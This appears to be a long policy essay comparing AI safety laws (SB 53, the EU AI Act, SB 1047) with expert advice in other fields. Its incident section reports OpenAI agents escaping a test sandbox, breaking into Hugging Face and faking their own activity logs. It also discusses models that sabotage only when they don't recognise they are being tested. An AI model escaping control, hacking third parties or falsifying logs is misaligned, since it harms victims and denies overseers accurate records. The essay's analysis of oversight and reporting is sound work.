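The industry has much more money to spend on lobbying. The campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, senior Commission officials held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with the industry. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. Meta's total includes lobbying on privacy, child safety and other subjects, so the company spent less than that on AI.

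Campaign spending grew even faster. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. They created it to back candidates who oppose what they regard as excessive AI regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own political funds.

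Supporters of stricter rules responded with Public First, a network led by two former members of Congress. One of them, Brad Carson, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave the network $20 million, a large sum for safety campaigners but only a fifth of the funding Leading the Future had announced at its launch.

Anthropic's donation makes it harder to describe this as a contest between companies and safety researchers, because Anthropic employs many safety researchers, wants some regulation and would have to obey it. If Anthropic supports a law and Meta opposes it, whether the law passes the opposition test depends on which company counts as "industry".

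The totals also measure effort rather than influence. Groups spend the most where they expect a close fight, so heavy spending can be a sign that a group is losing. The gap in resources weakens the claim that safety groups dominate AI policy through money, but a few well-placed advisers may still achieve more than a large advertising budget. To find out, investigators would need records of who met whom and which clauses changed afterwards, but American legislatures publish very little of that information.

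## Judging how a flawed rule performs against the ideal

The rules now in force fall short of what safety researchers favour, whoever shaped them. They may still be useful, and adding a requirement that researchers want wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. A fair judgement compares the harm a rule prevents with the harm that realistic alternatives would have prevented. There is little evidence on this so far, but an incident in July 2026 offers a partial test, in which the European Union's rules did somewhat better than California's.

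### Two warnings from economics

*The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, showed that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily improve matters. Suppose a monopoly runs polluting factories and the government can't limit the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would normally help, because competing firms sell more at lower prices. But here they would also pollute more, and the harm from the extra pollution could outweigh the benefit to customers.

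AI rules can have the same problem. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use (quoted on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office). The law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a reporting duty gives companies a reason to skip risk assessments or do them less carefully. A duty to report risks could therefore leave a company knowing less about its own models, yet still earn the law a point for including a policy that safety researchers favour.

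By contrast, Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969) criticised economists who compare real institutions with an ideal that nobody can supply, which he called the "nirvana" approach. He wanted them to compare real arrangements with each other. Otherwise, he argued, they tend to assume the alternative must be better, forget what it costs, or imagine people will behave better than they do.

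By Demsetz's standard, someone who objects that SB 53 has no audit has to compare it with the realistic alternative. In 2025 that was probably no law at all, since Governor Newsom had already vetoed a bill with an audit. Likewise, opponents of regulation who object that a licensing agency would be slow and short of experts have to compare it with companies policing themselves under commercial pressure.

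### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed law would cover 75 of 100 AI projects. Each of those 75 has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. The 25 projects the law wouldn't cover are less careful, and each has a 3% chance. Without the law, we should expect 0.75 accidents from each group, or 1.5 in all.

The law cuts the risk of a covered project to 0.6%, and the expected number of accidents falls from 1.5 to 1.2. But some companies find the law a nuisance and move their projects out of its coverage, where the risk is 3%. Each move adds 0.024 expected accidents, the difference between 3% and 0.6%. The gain of 0.3 is gone once 12.5 projects have moved, or one in six of those covered.

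| Situation | Covered projects | Other projects | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 75 at 1% | 25 at 3% | 1.5 |
| Law, nobody moves | 75 at 0.6% | 25 at 3% | 1.2 |
| Law, 12 projects move | 63 at 0.6% | 37 at 3% | 1.488 |
| Law, 13 projects move | 62 at 0.6% | 38 at 3% | 1.512 |

A company can avoid a rule's coverage without going abroad, for example by training a model with slightly less computing power than the threshold or by keeping its best model in-house.

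The result depends heavily on the assumption that a project becomes more dangerous when it moves. If each project kept its original 1% risk after moving, a move would add only 0.004 accidents. Even if all 75 moved, the total would only return to 1.5, so the law could never do worse than no law. Whether projects would be run less carefully after moving matters as much as how many would move, though people who debate whether regulation drives AI development elsewhere usually focus on the number.

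A stricter law could still reduce accidents if more projects moved out of its reach. If it cut the covered risk to 0.2%, the total would fall to 0.9 accidents, and 21 projects could move before the gain disappeared. However, a stricter law would probably also drive more projects away. Alternatively, extending the original law to ten of the uncovered projects would prevent a further 0.24 accidents, nearly as many as the law already prevented.

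Nobody knows the real numbers for frontier AI. The example is useful mainly because it shows which numbers we would need.

### What can go wrong with each kind of rule

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, examined four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They describe two ways a proposal can fail. In a regulatory mismatch, companies comply with the rule but the harm it was aimed at continues. In a value conflict, the rule serves one goal at the expense of another, such as safety at the expense of competition.

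| Rule | Technical problem | Institutional problem | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need experts to check what they receive | May be ineffective, or weigh more heavily on some companies |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Too many filings, evasion, poor coordination between agencies | Officials learn more, but independent evaluation may suffer |
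| Licensing | One standard has to fit a model with many uses | Supervision and enforcement | May protect established companies |
| Auditing | Experts may not agree on uniform criteria | Auditors have to stay independent | Effective but expensive |

Guha and colleagues' main example of a mismatch is biological weapons. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had given students without scientific training worrying information about pandemics within an hour. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more good than controls on language models. Their objection to the MIT study was reasonable, but it is now a poor guide to newer models, because developers can't always rule out that these models give novices meaningful help. It is still right to ask how much a model adds to what people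 can already do.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short version of the same work, especially recommends reporting of harmful incidents and third-party audits with government oversight, because both would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff. It raises doubts about licensing, which would take months or years to set up and could shut out smaller developers. People who worried about rushed regulation therefore reached similar conclusions to the safety experts surveyed in 2023, who strongly supported audits and incident reporting.

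Guha and colleagues deliberately left out political feasibility. This is a real limitation, because an audit requirement that a governor vetoes prevents nothing.

### Disclosure without standards

SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law's value therefore depends on what companies choose to put in their safety frameworks.

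*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI completed in December 2025, graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had thought of yet, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

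In many frameworks, companies also promise only that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". An attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise. Several companies measure their risks against those of their competitors, which would let the whole industry become less careful without anyone breaking a commitment.

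Demsetz would have asked what SaferAI was comparing the frameworks with when it gave them a low median score of 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and the assessors concede that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. They also graded the companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their actual practices.

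SaferAI's other benchmark is more useful. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one developer has already made each of these commitments, so it is hard to call any of them impossible. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices added up to 75% and the median was 20%. A legislature that wanted to raise standards without asking for anything untried could start there, for example by requiring an executive responsible for risk.

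Mandatory publication hasn't stopped companies from weakening their promises. In its latest safety index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the company publishes them with a justification. Publication did at least let outsiders notice the changes.

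### Tests that can't prove what matters

Stricter laws rely on testing, which has limits that legislation can't remove. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't establish some of the things regulators most want to know. Suppose two models pass every test for sabotage, but one would never sabotage anything, while the other would if it didn't recognise that it was being tested. Their test records are identical, so more tests of the same kind won't tell them apart.

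Behavioural tests can still show that a dangerous capability is present, and Seth and Sankarapu accept them for narrower questions such as bias. They object to using these tests to claim that something is absent, particularly hidden objectives or deception of the developer. To support such claims, they would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple statistical tests for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

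That would still produce many false alarms. If a model gave a million answers a day and ten were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all ten and also flag about 10,000 honest answers. Probes also need access to a model's internals, which outside testers rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the science of reading a model's internals isn't yet mature enough to settle these questions.

The paper compares the access that 21 laws, bills and policies seem to assume with the access independent testers normally have. It argues that wider access could close the gap for the EU's Article 55, but that current tools can't close it for SB 53. The second claim is odd, since SB 53 requires a company to describe its tests and report the results honestly, but doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. The paper acknowledges that its ratings involve judgement about what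 a verifier ought to be able to obtain.

Their argument applies better to stricter rules. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the FRONTIER Act's independent verification both depend on someone being able to tell how dangerous a model is. A regulator who mistakes a clean test record for proof of safety might approve a model that a more cautious regulator with no test results would have held back. This is another case of the problem of the second best, because a law can improve its testing requirements while the tests stay just as unreliable.

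Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found similar gaps in laws and policies from the EU, the United States and China. They reported that many kinds of risk had no evaluations, and that it was unclear how far to trust the evaluations that did exist. They recommend more research and more technical staff in government, rather than fewer rules. Legislators don't have to wait for perfect tests, but they should not treat a passed test as proof that a system is safe.

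### Old thresholds, internal models and too few staff

Compute thresholds become less accurate every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with 1.25 × 10^25, far below the American thresholds. In three years it would take about 4.4 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold too.

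According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements in models also increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to produce each answer. SB 53's threshold counts later training, but not the computing power a model uses when it answers. Rising budgets also push more models above any fixed threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Officials can therefore end up supervising too many unimportant models while missing dangerous ones that were cheap to train.

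Regulators also have to rely on companies to declare that they have crossed a threshold. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for verifying whether someone was training a large model. Building monitoring into chips, as some have proposed, might eventually provide one.

The lack of coverage for internal models is a bigger gap. Arnold and Llerena expect the models companies use in-house to be more capable than anything the public can buy, and to run with fewer safeguards, especially during tests. They find it confusing that some state laws limit the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, since the federal government would normally deal with a threat to national security. A state agency could receive a worrying report without the expertise to understand it or permission to pass it on.

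Staff shortages, like the one in the EU's evaluation unit, make all of these problems worse. In August 2026, seven months after California's SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She is the legislator responsible for the subject, as chair of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, and if she can't tell, the public is unlikely to be able to.

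### The Hugging Face incident as a test of the law

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its part five days later. Incident reporting exists for events like this, in which a developer lost control of its agents and they harmed a third party, but nobody died. Officials could have learned from it before something worse happened.

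| Law | Position in July 2026 | Did it require a report? | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state | No required report |
| RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | No | Nothing |
| SB 315 | Signed that month, main duties not yet in force | No | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force, fines from 2 August | Disputed | Early notice to officials, then formal questions |

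The three American laws define a reportable incident in the same way, so the New York and Illinois laws would probably have done no better if they had been in force. Because the incident caused no injuries or enormous damage, only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply. Arnold and Llerena break this category into three conditions. The first is deception, which the agents may have used, though it is hard to define. The second, that the agents acted "outside" an evaluation designed to produce the behaviour, was probably met, because OpenAI was testing their hacking and did not plan for them to attack a real company. The third, that the incident demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet.

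KQED reads the exemption for evaluations more broadly, reporting that the law exempts the sort of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better, since the law exempts only tests designed to elicit that particular deception.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month the nonprofit METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the incident involved deception. California had decided that no report was necessary before it had facts that might have required one. Arnold and Llerena had identified this flaw in July, noting that a company can escape reporting an incident because nobody yet knows how serious it is, even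 though a report is how officials would find out.

A report might not have helped much anyway, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of any incident that is unexpected or reveals a security failure, even if it does no harm. A company could first send a brief notice, then send the details once it had dealt with the emergency. They would also let a regulator change the list of reportable events as it learned more.

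### What the European rules produced

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. OpenAI informed the European Commission before telling the public, as did Anthropic, which had found similar break-ins during its own tests, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged these inadequate and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By mid-October, the office had neither found a breach nor punished anyone, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

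Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied at all. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the European market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models a company never releases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

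Two other incidents suggest that the duty works unevenly. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report after thousands of agents used a German website for developers as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident known as RubyGems. The article notes that the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

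Even so, the EU's rules produced more than California's. European officials could legally demand answers and fine a company for misleading ones. Without the Act, they would have had to rely on goodwill. This fits the two laws' scores, but neither law prevented the break-in, and a single incident can't show that a higher score generally leads to better results.

### How much depended on OpenAI's choices

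Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from voluntary disclosure. After the break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to Hardwareluxx, so one company's openness may have led to another's. But OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. The researchers could examine only an 18-day period, although the company had seen irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. An investigator with legal powers could have asked about both.

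In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he relied on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests. He didn't sue under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified.

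OpenAI has an interest in making this complaint, but voluntary disclosure does have this weakness. A company that reveals an incident invites lawsuits and hearings that a rival may avoid by keeping quiet. Mandatory reporting to a regulator would reduce that disadvantage because rivals would have to report too.

Senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigned for the bill, told Mission Local that California could by now have started setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. They are probably right about reporting, since SB 1047 defined an incident much more broadly. The claim about prevention is more speculative. The bill's first audits would have been due only in 2026, and an auditor might not have spotted a weakness that OpenAI's own engineers had missed.

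### Would an imperfect pause backfire?

The strictest demand raises the same problem in its sharpest form. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause of the kind governments might really adopt would increase the risk of catastrophe. She gave three main reasons:

- Alignment researchers learn by trying their ideas on real models, and a pause would leave them with GPT-4 or weaker ones.
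- Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended.
- Research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

Invented numbers can illustrate the second reason. Suppose the computing power available for a single training run doubles every year. Without a pause, developers would go through three doublings in three years and could study the models at each stage. If a pause stopped training for those three years but chip production continued, the first model afterwards could use eight times as much computing power as the last one before it. Developers would have skipped the intermediate models that might have given them a warning.

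Belrose was also fairly optimistic about alignment. Developers can inspect and adjust everything inside an AI model, which nobody can do with a human brain, and she thought existing methods were already working quite well. Someone who shares that view would expect a pause to bring less benefit and to do more harm by interrupting the research.

Supporters of a pause can answer the second and third objections by designing it differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would track chips, restrict research into better algorithms and include China, so developers would have fewer places to move to and less progress to store up during the pause. David Manheim, writing in the same online debate as Belrose, also had in mind an international system built up over time rather than an overnight halt in one country. But Belrose was criticising a *realistic* pause, and she doubted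 that governments would agree to anything so thorough, so a stricter treaty answers her only if it is achievable.

Demsetz's test applies to her argument too. She has to compare a flawed pause with the development that would actually happen without one, in which companies under pressure may not stop to study each new model. According to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI missed or ignored early signs that its agents had escaped. If so, access to powerful models doesn't guarantee that a company learns from them in time.

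Her first objection has also weakened with time. A pause today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, and Seth and Sankarapu's paper suggests that they still have plenty to learn about the internals of existing models. But people learned something from the Hugging Face incident that they might not have learned from a weaker model, which supports Belrose's point about learning from experience. Her optimism about alignment looks harder to defend after a year of such incidents.

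Her third objection is still strong. Wiener has not called for a full pause, partly because anyone can already download capable open models, many of them developed overseas. In September 2026 he joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, in asking the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that third parties would verify it. In the terms of the worked example, this would keep the most important projects covered, since a company that slowed down would fall less far behind if its closest rivals slowed down too. Developers outside the agreement could still catch up, so it would probably work better as a brief slowdown than as a long halt.

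A pause in only one country, without limits on chips, could well do more harm than good. The case against an international pause is weaker and depends mostly on whether governments could enforce it.

### Does a weak law lead to a stronger one?

A law that does little today may still be worthwhile if it makes a better one easier to pass, but it may do lasting harm if legislators treat the problem as solved. There has been evidence for both effects since 2025.

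The best evidence of progress comes from Illinois, which copied most of SB 53 and added an audit. Legislators there could focus on the audit because California had already settled the rest. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* links the request to the Hugging Face incident, which the law did not cover. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained and tested, particularly conduct that could get past another company's security. SB 53 gave OpenAI and its critics a specific text to amend, and the incident showed where that text fell short.

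New York's experience suggests the opposite, because Governor Hochul had the state's stricter bill rewritten to resemble SB 53. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well, Hochul would have had no ready-made alternative, though she might have vetoed the New York bill. Her changes weakened that bill before Illinois's law went further, so the three state laws were not the steady advance that KTVU presents.

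A weak law can also help politicians defend their rejection of a stronger one. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That description is fair, since the state must review the law's definitions every year, but nobody may act on those reviews. Some early technology laws, such as the American copyright act of 1998, have kept their basic design for decades.

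The effect of a weak law seems to depend less on how weak it is than on whether others can go beyond it. Illinois could add an audit requirement because no federal law stopped it. If Congress had imposed SB 53's terms nationwide and barred states from adding requirements, the Hugging Face incident would have exposed the same gap, but only Congress could have closed it.

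## How often expert advice becomes policy in other fields

American cities that tested small improvements to their letters and emails later adopted about a quarter of them. That is a reasonable starting point for forecasting whether a government will follow expert advice. But the rate was 67% when a city only had to change something it already did, and 12% when it had to keep doing something new. Both rates are probably too high for rules that a powerful industry opposes.

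Larger cases show why the rate at which expert advice becomes policy varies so much. Governments largely followed the scientists who warned about the ozone layer, but they have mostly set carbon prices well below what economists recommend. The cases can be compared by how united the experts were, how much the policy cost and who paid, and how far the result fell short of the advice.

### Cities that tested their own ideas

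*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. In one trial, people with unpaid traffic fines got either the usual letter or a simpler one, and the researchers counted how many in each group paid within three months. Across all the trials, about 15% of people did what the city wanted without the new messages, and the new messages raised that share by an average of 1.9 percentage points.

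From March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it still used the version it had tested. In 20 of 73 cases (27%), it did. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the ideas that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had done nothing or made things worse.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but kept the message in only 6 of the 52 cases where they had created it for the trial. Experts had expected a gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups, but it was 55. Cities that dropped a new message sent nothing in its place.

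DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. Postage costs don't explain the gap, which was about the same for emails. When asked what would help them adopt successful ideas, city officials rated priority from their leaders highest and stronger evidence near the bottom. Evidence did seem to matter where a routine already existed. Among the 21 trials of messages that cities were already sending, adoption was 90% when the result was statistically significant and 45% when it wasn't, though 21 trials are too few to be sure how large the difference is.

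These were easy conditions, since the cities had volunteered, the changes cost little, and officials had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. A proposal to audit AI companies has none of these advantages. However, a legislature is less likely to forget an AI system that has broken into other companies' computers than a mayor is to forget a letter about sewer bills.

Other studies have found broadly similar rates. DellaVigna and colleagues cite one that found that 24% of 41 American-funded development projects grew to reach more than a million people, and another that found that China extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country. The Chinese rate may be higher partly because central ministries took part in the experiments.

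### Mayors who heard the evidence

Most safety researchers are in a position closer to that of outsiders who bring research to a politician who hasn't asked for it, a situation the city study didn't cover. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested this in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) at a convention for Brazilian mayors. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter explained what earlier trials had found about such letters and handed out a short summary.

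About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. Attending had raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21 points. Averaged over all invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, the gain was about four points.

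In a separate experiment with 764 local officials, Hjort and colleagues found that most wanted research and learned from it. Officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes, and they changed their beliefs more after seeing large studies than small ones. About a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all. Officials showed little sign of dismissing findings they disliked.

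So politicians do respond to research when someone presents it to them, but this was also a favourable test. Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, they bring in money, and a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without persuading a legislature. The researchers also couldn't rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked as well. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data, the session appeared to have more effect on cities that already sent letters. This fits their own result, but a different model explained the data about as well.

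### Ozone and the experts who agreed

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC use by about half, and in 1990 they agreed to end it.

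The political scientist Peter Haas used this case to develop the idea of an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and diplomacy, defines it as a network of recognised experts who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging whether a claim is true;
- a policy aim.

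The second and third items distinguish such a network from an interest group. Haas argues that a network's members would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their account of the problem, whereas an interest group would carry on. Politicians turn to these networks when they are unsure what is happening or even what is in their own interest, often only after a crisis or shock.

The ozone scientists and their allies in government fitted this description well. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, concludes that this group affected the timing and strictness of the rules. Their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because that changed the situation for every other government and company.

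They did this without being certain. Their models left out many of the chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere, and the results depended heavily on guesses about future CFC use. If use grew by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%, the predicted damage to public health was 90% greater. In October 1987, the month after governments signed the treaty, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases were largely responsible for the ozone losses over Antarctica.

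Others give the scientists less credit. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, which compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 climate treaty that the United States rejected, emphasises national self-interest. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the ozone treaty would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2075, at a cost of $21 billion. Even acting alone would have been worthwhile for the United States. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, stresses the power of the companies that controlled the technology, because the solution was mainly technological. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, objected that the comparison plays down the differences between ozone and climate, and that cost-benefit analysis isn't a reliable guide.

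These explanations are more compatible than they look. The American government could calculate that a treaty was in its interest only because scientists had estimated how many skin cancers CFCs would cause. But if the estimates had shown that most of the benefit would go to other countries, the scientists would probably have achieved much less, even with equally strong evidence.

### The carbon price that economists recommend

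A carbon price makes polluters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, through a tax or by requiring them to buy permits. Economists like it because it lets each company and household find its own cheapest way to cut emissions. Few policy proposals have had as much support from the relevant profession. In 2019, more than 3,500 American economists, including 28 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for a carbon tax that would rise every year, with the revenue returned to citizens in equal payments.

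In 2017 an international commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern recommended carbon prices of $40 to $80 a tonne by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030. According to the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing* (2025), carbon taxes and permit schemes covered about 28% of the world's emissions, at an average price of roughly $19 a tonne. The average across all emissions, including unpriced ones, was a little over $5, about a tenth of the lowest price recommended for 2030. The previous year's edition found that less than 1% of global emissions carried a price within the recommended range, adjusted for inflation.

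The economists were united, so cost explains the shortfall better than disagreement among them does. A price of $50 a tonne adds about 44 cents to a gallon of petrol, and drivers see it every time they fill up. The benefits are spread over the whole world and mostly come later. Canada returned most of the revenue from its fuel charge to households, but the charge stayed unpopular. Mark Carney, a former central banker who had long supported carbon pricing, ended the charge in 2025 as one of his first acts as prime minister. He kept the price on large industrial polluters, which voters don't pay directly.

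Advice that governments adopt only in part can still be useful. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024), Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues examined 21 schemes and found substantial emissions reductions in at least 17, although most had low prices. Many governments have adopted carbon pricing but almost none at the recommended price, so a forecaster's count of successes depends on whether the price has to match.

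### Biologists who wrote their own rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium, such as one carrying genes from a tumour virus, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

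About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines that were, if anything, stricter than the meeting's proposals.

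Here policy followed expert advice very closely and within 18 months. The experts were fairly united, although some thought the precautions excessive. The burden fell mainly on the scientists themselves, who had to delay experiments and build safer laboratories. The NIH guidelines also didn't need a new law, because the agency could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients overseas, and lost research funding as a result.

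The NIH guidelines didn't bind private companies, though most said they would comply voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in the late 1970s that would have made the rules universal, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. By then many biologists had concluded that the original fears were exaggerated, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979. No disaster followed, which suggests that the biologists were right, though they may have been lucky.

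Critics object that the scientists also chose which questions to ask. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and few people outside science had any say. There was a wider debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, where in 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments until a panel of residents had studied them, and then allowed them with some extra safeguards. When experts write the rules, a close match between advice and policy is almost guaranteed, so the match is weak evidence that the rules serve everyone else.

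### Nuclear power and the price of strictness

Nuclear power raises the opposite worry, that a government may regulate a dangerous technology too strictly. American regulators require plant operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limit. They assume that any dose adds some risk of cancer. Critics such as the engineer Jack Devanney, in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), argue that this rule has no natural stopping point, because whenever plants become cheaper to build, regulators can decide that another safety measure is now affordable. The public blames regulators for accidents but not for plants that nobody built, so regulators have little reason to stop adding requirements.

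The harm from not building nuclear plants could be large. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. A large reactor produces around eight terawatt-hours a year. If strict rules stopped a company from building one and a coal plant produced the electricity instead, about 200 more people would die each year. The true figure is often lower, because modern coal plants with good filters are cleaner than this average and a gas plant would do much less harm.

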